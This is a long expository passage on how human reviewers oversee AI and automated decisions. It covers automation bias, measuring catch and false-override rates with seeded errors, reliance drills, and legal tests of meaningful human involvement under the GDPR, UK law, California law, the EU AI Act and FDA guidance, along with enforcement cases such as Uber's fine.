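Warnings can also make people reject good outputs. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish family doctors judged cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a test signal. Some were told that the signal came from an AI, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, a common urine test. The doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. A course that taught these doctors to be more sceptical could easily raise their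 false override rate.

Training probably works better if reviewers practise on real files and find out which of their decisions were wrong. The evidence is only correlational and comes from Berger's comparison of experiments with and without feedback. Reviewers also need to know what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or learning where the AI was weak. An insurer could teach its handlers that the service often misreads blurred photographs of leaks, and show them some of its past mistakes.

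### What to measure

The approval rate doesn't show whether the review step catches errors. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its outputs, but so does a reviewer who rejects 2% at random and misses nearly every error.

The *catch rate* is more informative, but the insurer can't calculate it from ordinary records because nobody knows about the errors handlers missed. Instead, the insurer can mix seeded errors, which are outputs it knows to be wrong, with real outputs. The catch rate is then the number of seeded errors a handler stops or corrects, divided by the number she sees.

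To measure the *false override rate*, an expert can recheck every label that handlers changed. If handlers change 295 labels out of 10,000 and the expert finds that 95 of those labels were right, the handlers have wrongly changed 95 of about 9,500 correct labels, or 1%. Planting correct outputs would be much slower, because the insurer would need about 1,500 of them to measure a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

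*Time per case* can reveal reviews that are too quick to be real. A handler who approves a ten-page file in six seconds hasn't read it. A long time is weaker evidence that she has, because she may have left the file open while she answered the phone. The spread of times is more useful than the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of six-second approvals.

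*Reversals on appeal* reveal some mistakes, but the reversal rate depends on who chooses to appeal. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 20% of the wrongly refused policyholders appeal, compared with 2% of the others. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 20 of 38, or 53%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. If it then makes appealing easier, and the shares who appeal rise to 40% and 10%, it reverses 40 of 130, or 31%. The reversal rate falls even though the quality of the original decisions hasn't changed.

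### How many errors to plant

The number of seeded errors determines how precise the estimated catch rate is. For a 95% margin of *m* on either side, the insurer needs about:

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

The formula gives the largest number of seeded errors when *c* is 50%, so planners who don't know the catch rate use that value. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires about 96 seeded errors, and a margin of five points requires about 384.

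Far fewer seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches nothing. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing 30 seeded errors in a row. If a reviewer misses all 30, we can therefore be 95% confident that her catch rate is below about 10%.

An insurer that seeds one error per handler each working day needs over four months to show a single handler 96 of them. Ten handlers would together see that many in two weeks, but the result would be a team average, with a wider margin of error if some handlers are much better than others. The insurer could seed more errors each day, but people look harder when errors are common. If the service errs on 1% of claims and seeded errors make up another 5% of the queue, handlers see errors about six times as often as usual, and their measured catch rate will probably be too high.

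The errors must also resemble real ones. In a 2026 mammography study, researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes these changes as plausible without being obviously wrong. An insurer could reuse mistakes uncovered by appeals and random samples, such as the burst pipe that the service took for a slow leak. The test would still cover only the kinds of error the insurer already knows about.

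The insurer can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes by showing the same files, without a label, to other handlers. If 80% of them decide correctly, but only 60% of those who see the wrong label do, the label accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 40% failure rate, and the difficulty of the files accounts for the rest.

### Two standards of success

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A deployer can also use Schlicker's two standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and no worse than the unaided person.

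In Recchia's first study, participants answered 55% of questions correctly before consulting the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone answered 75% correctly. The participants therefore met the standard of doing no worse than unaided people, but they did worse than the model alone, and the four-point gap was statistically significant. An organisation that had previously used people alone could report that AI had reduced their errors from 45% to 29%, even though using the model's answers directly would have reduced errors to 25%.

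People reviewing AI outputs may also do no better than people working without AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. Such an average can hide losses on particular cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided. Deployers should therefore compare people's performance with and without AI separately for cases where the AI output is right and cases where it is wrong, as Buçinca did.

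The insurer could test both standards directly by having experts establish the right answer for a set of claims, then comparing the accuracy of the service's labels, handlers without the labels, and handlers with them. If handlers record an answer before they see the label, the insurer already has the unaided result. Small improvements take many claims to confirm. If the error rate is 5% in one group of claims and 4% in another, the insurer needs about 6,700 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It usually needs fewer claims if it compares the methods on the same ones.

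The formula for the error rate after review gives an easier way to test whether handlers beat the AI. Suppose the service errs 5% of the time, handlers wrongly change 1% of correct labels, and a test with 96 seeded errors estimates their catch rate at between 30% and 50%. Review would then leave between 345 and 445 errors in every 10,000 claims, compared with 500 without review, so it reduces errors even at the lowest catch rate. If the service erred only 2% of the time, the same handlers would leave between 198 and 238 errors, compared with 200 without review, and the test would be too imprecise to justify keeping them for accuracy alone.

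### Planting errors in live work

An error planted to test a reviewer can do harm if the reviewer lets it through. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure for planting errors at work, which they compare to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. They recommend planning the errors, assessing the risks, looking for harm after each drill and explaining the results to staff. The paper is a proposal and contains no evidence yet that the drills improve anyone's decisions.

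Unannounced drills during ordinary work are the most realistic, but also the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people work under time pressure or make irreversible decisions. A hospital manager could schedule drills to avoid emergencies, and some doctors could have the power to suspend drills altogether. In nuclear command and control, the researchers would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

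The insurer can remove most of the danger by planting copies of closed claims, with the personal details changed, and making sure that the handler's decisions on them have no effect in the payment program. No policyholder then receives a wrong letter or waits longer because her file was used in a test. The handler still spends time on the copies, so a test with 96 seeded errors at four minutes each takes about six and a half hours. Copies are harder to arrange when a doctor is examining a patient in person.

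The drills also deceive the staff. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked at any moment, or switch to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. Others may over-correct and reject sound advice, so the insurer should measure false overrides before and after it introduces the drills. It can tell handlers that the queue contains seeded errors without revealing which files contain them, and show handlers what they missed soon afterwards.

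Hunter and colleagues suggest giving people who miss the errors a simple warning first, then a course if they keep missing them. When failures are widespread, they suggest changing the decision process or, in extreme cases, removing the AI. If nearly every handler misses the plumber's invoice because it is the ninth document in the file, the insurer should move it to the top of the screen before sending anyone on a course.

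## What the law counts as human involvement

Many legal protections against automated decisions apply only when no human is involved. If any click by an employee counts as human involvement, an organisation can avoid those protections cheaply. Suppose the insurer's handlers approve each "refuse" label after five seconds, without opening the file. At £25 an hour, this costs about £350 per 10,000 claims, compared with about £16,700 for four-minute reviews. The policyholder with the ruined kitchen gets the same letter as she would if no one had reviewed the label, but the insurer can claim that a person decided her case.

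Legislators and regulators have responded by setting conditions for reviewers. Most of them require the reviewer to be competent, to have information about the case and to have the authority to change the result. Few address how much time she needs.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known rule against fully automated decisions is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person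 ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Regulation doesn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities advised that a token gesture is not enough. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are influential but do not bind the courts.

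An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan, and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

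The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court interpreted "decision" broadly, to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because lenders drew strongly on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless one of its exceptions applies. The prohibition applies even if the person concerned never objects.

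The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, the rules on automated decisions would have required the bank, not SCHUFA, to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The same reasoning could extend to the company that supplies the claims service. If the insurer refuses nearly every claim that the service labels "refuse", the supplier may itself be making automated decisions, even though one of the insurer's handlers approves each letter.

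The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. How often the lender follows low scores is an imperfect guide, for the same reason that a reviewer's approval rate is. The CJEU didn't have to decide whether proof that loan officers carefully check each case would take the score outside the article.

The EDPS recommends that deployers presume a decision is automated whenever their operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though it offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. It gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's ratings.

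### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The equivalent rule for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same words. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes them as more permissive than the old ones. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

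The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence it;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
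- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria should apply to every decision about a person. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If an insurer sends 1,200 of its 10,000 daily outputs to handlers and uses the other 8,800 directly, those 8,800 are still automated, however carefully the handlers review the rest. The ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant, so any refusals among the 8,800 would probably need the legal safeguards.

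The reviewer must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits automatically, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. These decisions lack meaningful human involvement, so an insurer can't count its appeals process as review. A veto window meets this timing requirement only for the letters that the handler actually considers before five o'clock. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

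The ICO contrasts this with a company whose clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. An HR manager reviews the attendance data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO doesn't specify whether she asks the employee for his side. If the clock was faulty, she could review the data conscientiously and still issue an undeserved warning.

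Reviewers may also have formal authority that they don't feel free to use. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes the ICO's 2019 advice that reviewers need to be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. The ICO also warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and can't show that they properly assessed them. This is a better test than the approval rate alone, because a reviewer who agrees with an accurate system can still produce evidence of her work.

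The EDPS uses the grading of English school exams in 2020 as an example of human involvement without authority. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Employers seem to have trouble telling decision support from decision-making. The ICO's 2026 report on recruitment drew on evidence from about 30 employers. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, some tools that employers described as decision support were in practice making the decisions. The regulator concluded that employers needed more safeguards than they appeared to have, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact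 assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

People can lose rights when an organisation passes the test. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the Act's specific safeguards, including the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influences the result. The policyholder could therefore have more rights under these rules if software alone refuses her claim than if a handler reads the file and wrongly agrees with the refusal.

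For decisions by public authorities, Huq finds a partial answer in an older duty to make reasonable inquiries, known as the *Tameside* duty after the case of that name. He argues that an official who relies substantially on AI should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case. Courts apply the duty leniently and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Because it is a public-law duty, it might help someone denied a benefit by a government office but not a private insurer's customer.

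Australia avoids this problem in a new disclosure rule, which starts on 10 December 2026. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the rule also covers programs that are a key factor in a human decision, so an organisation can't avoid it just by having a person click to approve the output.

The UK test may still change. In June 2026 the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft under consultation. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In October 2026 the ICO also asked for evidence on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO cites human approval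 for high-risk actions as one emerging way to control agents, but accepts that approval steps may add friction.

### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or healthcare, must comply by January 2027. The rules apply if a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

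An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide. The final version dropped this, so the rules don't cover a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions. A business that decides automatically can sometimes avoid offering people an opt-out by letting them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act" of September 2026, bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading,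 the employer may not use it for the decision.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that analyses timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds she was on protected leave. The employer can't use the flag to dismiss her.

Under the California law, an employer can't use an output merely because the reviewer found nothing wrong with it. The reviewer needs evidence that supports it. In most other review steps, an output can go through even if the reviewer has doubts. For example, a claims handler who is unsure about a refusal may click "approve" because she has no firm reason to object.

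Asking a reviewer to corroborate an answer may encourage her to look for reasons to agree with it, as Recchia's participants may have done when they researched an AI's answers. The law also lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. Staff in Michigan who checked fraud findings against the computer's averaged wages could have "corroborated" thousands of false findings.

The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers may argue that the software was only one of several factors and that they didn't have to corroborate its output. The law is narrower than a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors.

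Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the new law and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Most accounts give 1 July 2027 as the start date, though one gives 1 January.

On the same day, Newsom signed a healthcare law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The governor's office says in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) that the new laws ensure doctors can use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in a patient's care. A doctor who has that right may still follow a wrong AI suggestion, as the experiments with radiologists and physicians showed.

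### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, whether or not their decisions are solely automated. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a manager formally chooses whom to hire.

The household claims service probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Its decisions about policyholders would still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the insurer used the service directly in the EU.

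Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible and identify others for the deployer to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

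The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. A provider would have difficulty meeting these requirements with a screen that showed only the word "refuse" and an "approve" button, however competent the deployer's staff were.

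Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but Qazi's trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness may not protect them much. The Act neither limits how often people may follow wrong outputs nor requires deployers to measure it. Providers could still address the bias through screen design, for example by showing the evidence next to the label.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm a person is who she claims to be, such as face unlock on a phone. Police, border and asylum authorities are also exempt where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under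 EU or national law.

Because both people have to confirm the match, either can stop a false one. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both. But they would also reject more correct matches than one person would. If each recognised 95% of correct matches, both would confirm only about 90%. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because two people who look alike can fool both reviewers. The Act's preamble suggests it may be enough for the system to log the two confirmations automatically, but nobody could tell from such a log whether either reviewer had made a real comparison.

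These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. In November 2026, *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) still gave December 2027 as the date for most companies. McClune complained that nobody had explained exactly how to carry out or enforce the oversight requirement, or who the overseer should be.

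### When a doctor has no time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes the reviewer's time into account. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinical decision isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. As with the GDPR, a claim about the human reviewer can put a tool outside the regulator's authority.

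Under the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, software for critical, urgent decisions does not meet the criterion that a doctor be able to review the basis of its recommendations, because the doctor is unlikely to have time. An alarm that warns of sepsis or a stroke therefore remains a medical device, even if it displays the full basis for its warning and a doctor makes the final decision.

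In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation as more likely to cause automation bias than software that offered several options, and generally regulated single-recommendation software as a device. Under the 2026 version, the agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria.

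Concern about urgent decisions fits Swaroop's experiments, in which time pressure made people follow more bad recommendations when they saw them first. But the rule is about the urgency of the patient's condition, not the doctor's workload. A doctor with two minutes to do ten minutes of paperwork would be just as unable to check a recommendation about a patient who isn't urgently ill.

### Comparing the tests

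Apart from California's dismissal law, which sets its main condition on the evidence, these rules can be compared by what the reviewer needs:

| Rule | Competence | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Competent to change the decision | All the relevant data | No minimum | To change the decision |
| UK draft guidance | Trained in the system's logic, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies; no minimum | To alter the decision |
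| California privacy rules | Able to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | No minimum | To make or change the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | Enough to interpret the output correctly | No minimum; deployer must provide support | To disregard, override or reverse the output |
| FDA guidance | A health professional | The basis for the recommendation | Enough to review that basis | To reach an independent judgement |

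None of the rules in the table sets a minimum review time, which would be hard to do for cases as different as a misfiled email and a cancer scan. But a review can still be too short to meet another requirement. If a Cigna doctor really spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, she could not have considered the patient's record, so the review would fail any test that requires her to consider the relevant data.

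The tests also deal with the reviewer's circumstances more than her results. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were qualified, could see the mammogram and could enter any rating, but they corrected few of the wrong suggestions. A hospital with similar staff might satisfy most of the tests on paper. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* warns about the opposite case, a reviewer who meets a requirement for a person to be present but lacks the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system.

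### The argument against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence he reviewed suggested that people mostly can't.

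He then argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. A government office that wants to buy a doubtful risk score can answer critics by promising that an official will make the final decision, though this does not improve the score. If the score later harms someone, the office and the vendor can blame the official who approved it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this shift of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), drawing on accidents with automated machinery. In one, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators didn't realise that a valve was stuck open, and investigators at first put much of the blame on them. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed.

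The claims handler is in a similar position when she approves a wrong refusal. The insurer chose her daily quota, the order of the documents and the wording on the screen, but her name is in the file. Elish's cases are well-publicized accidents, so they do not show how often ordinary reviewers take the blame for wrong decisions.

The evidence on Green's first argument has become more mixed since 2022. Most of the experiments described earlier support him, but the Allegheny call screeners corrected many wrong scores, and people outperformed the AI on some tasks. Whether a mandate gives false reassurance therefore depends on the task and the evidence available to the reviewer. Green's proposal allows for this because it would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Agencies would have to submit both for public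 review before adopting the algorithm.

### Enforcing the duty

Supporters of mandates can reply that a legal duty gives regulators and courts something to enforce. Without one, a worker dismissed by software may have nobody to complain to. The duty can also keep the blame on the company, because regulators can fine it instead of the employee who clicked "approve".

In the largest example so far, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber's software, with no human intervention, had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings. Drivers can't earn money through the platform while their accounts are blocked,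 so the decisions affected them significantly.

Uber will appeal the fine, Sterling reports for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says its fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority hasn't published how many drivers the automated suspensions affected, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

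The fine shows that regulators will enforce Article 22, but it came six years after the first complaint, and the appeal may overturn it. The case was also comparatively easy legally, because the authority found no human involvement at all. It therefore doesn't settle how much a reviewer would have had to do to count as human involvement.

In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber's decisions to remove several drivers for alleged fraud weren't solely automated, because its staff had investigated the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human involvement may therefore have to prove that its reviewers did real work.

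Even successful enforcement doesn't fully answer Green. A company fined for having no reviewer can hire one who approves nearly everything, and a regulator would then have to show that the reviewer's involvement is only symbolic. Seeded errors could provide some of the evidence. If the insurer's handlers stop none of 30 seeded errors, their signatures are weak evidence against a claim that the software decides alone. If they stop half, the insurer has evidence that they influence decisions, but it still has to show that the handler who refused the kitchen claim considered the plumber's invoice.

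## What providers and users must disclose about human review

An insurer can seed errors to measure how many wrong refusals its handlers stop, but policyholders who are refused, journalists, and the company that built the software don't see the result. What they learn about the review depends on what the insurer and its supplier have to disclose.

Providers give deployers information so that staff can oversee a system. Organisations also inform the public so that outsiders can scrutinise their work, and inform affected people so that they can challenge decisions. Most disclosure rules require some description of the review step, but hardly any require evidence that it works.

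### From provider to deployer

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must also describe the human oversight measures required by Article 14, including the technical measures that help the deployer's staff interpret the outputs.

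The provider must also prepare technical documentation for regulators, with the contents listed in Annex IV. The documentation must include an assessment of which oversight measures the system needs and a description of how people can monitor and control the system. Deployers receive the instructions but have no general right to the technical documentation.

Suppose a company sells software that recommends prices for life insurance, which is a high-risk use. The company might explain in the instructions that an underwriter must approve each price, that the screen shows the three factors with the most weight, and that the underwriter can enter a different price. That would probably satisfy the part of Article 13 on oversight. The instructions would also give the software's accuracy, but the deployer still wouldn't know how many wrong prices an underwriter is likely to approve.

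The provider could test the screen on underwriters before selling the software to find out what share of errors they catch. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator might reasonably want such a test, but neither Article 13 nor Annex IV lists a catch rate among the required information.

For most high-risk uses other than biometrics, the provider checks its own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation afterwards and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some deployers, including public bodies, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers, must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight and notify the regulator of the results.

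None of these duties applies before December 2027, so there are no compliance figures yet. The household claims service probably isn't high-risk, so the insurer would have to negotiate for similar information in its contract with the supplier.

### From public bodies to the public

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. This can include tools that only score or sort cases. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't exempt a department from the duty, though it may exempt an organisation from rules that cover only solely automated decisions.

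The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has two tiers. The first is a plain summary for the general public, and the second has details for journalists, researchers and other specialists.

An early version, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), had three fields in which public bodies described how people and the tool worked together. "Process integration" covered how the tool fitted into the decision and how much influence it had. "Provided information" covered how much information, and what kind, the tool gave the decision maker. "Human decisions" covered the decisions that people took, "including human review options". Only "human decisions" was marked as required.

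The government released version 4 of the form in May 2025. A record published that December, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, has five fields about how staff use the tool:

- integration into broader operational process
- human review
- frequency and scale of usage
- required training
- appeals and review

There is no longer a separate field for the information the decision maker sees. A department can still describe it under another heading, but it is now easier to leave out. That is unfortunate, because a reviewer who sees the word "refuse" before opening the file may judge the case differently from one who sees only the file.

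Each organisation appoints someone to complete the form. The UK government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that the writing takes three to five hours once the information is available. The organisation's own lawyers, press officers and senior managers may have to approve the text. A central team then gives feedback and puts the record online.

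The guidance doesn't provide for anyone to inspect the review step itself. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments that want approval for some digital spending must explain how they are meeting the commitment to publish, but a department that answers "no" isn't automatically refused the money. As an extra check, Canadian federal departments commission and publish peer reviews of automated decision systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists compliance with the country's directive as one purpose.

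The number of UK records grew from 59 in May 2025 (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site). An undated page of the government's search index, *Document type*, lists 155.

Departments also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year. The UK government's *Working in the open* describes the result as a full picture of how central government services use data and algorithms. But the target didn't cover tools that departments had overlooked or introduced after March, or tools used by the agencies attached to departments. It also counted published records regardless of the quality of the reviews they described. In May 2025 the Government Digital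 Service still planned to assess whether the records were achieving their purpose.

### One record read closely

The December 2025 record, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), covers software that looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. New claimants can get these advances before their first benefit payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

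Under "Human review", DWP explains that the model refers high-risk requests to an employee before any money goes out. She looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines the request. DWP doesn't show her a risk score or tell her that a model made the referral. Her queue also includes requests from a randomly chosen control group.

This is a good design for preventing automation bias, because the employee has no suggestion to follow. She could still come to expect fraud if the control group is only a small part of her queue. DWP doesn't publish the proportions.

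Two parts of the record conflict. Under "Appeals and review", DWP writes that "All payment decisions are made by a human", but in the field on performance it compares delays with those for requests "that are approved automatically". Most likely, a person decides every refusal but many approvals go through without one. This is a sensible arrangement, similar to an insurer paying "pay" claims immediately and reviewing the refusals. But it is still direct use for the requests approved automatically, and someone who read only the field on appeals would wrongly think a person had made every payment decision.

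The main performance figure is also hard to interpret. DWP says the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random control group, but doesn't say how often employees found fraud in that group. If they found it in 2% of the control requests, they would find it in about 6% of those the model flagged, and the other 94% would come from honest people. If they found it in 20% of the control requests, the model would be right about 60% of the time when it flagged someone.

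DWP also calculates the figure from the employees' decisions, so when an employee wrongly declines an honest person's request, the model looks better.

The record lists "Required training" as "N/A". Perhaps employees need no training on the tool because they don't know they are checking its referrals, but the record doesn't explain. DWP withheld the scale of usage and 16 other fields under a law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. It did publish one figure on the delay to honest claimants. The median payment arrives a day later when an employee approves a high-risk request than when a request is approved automatically.

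The record includes no review time and no estimate of how often employees decline honest requests or approve fraudulent ones. DWP is well placed to estimate these error rates because its control group goes through the same review as the model's referrals. Experts could recheck a sample of decisions from each group, without knowing which group each decision came from, and publish how often the first employee was wrong.

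### Full, partial or no automation

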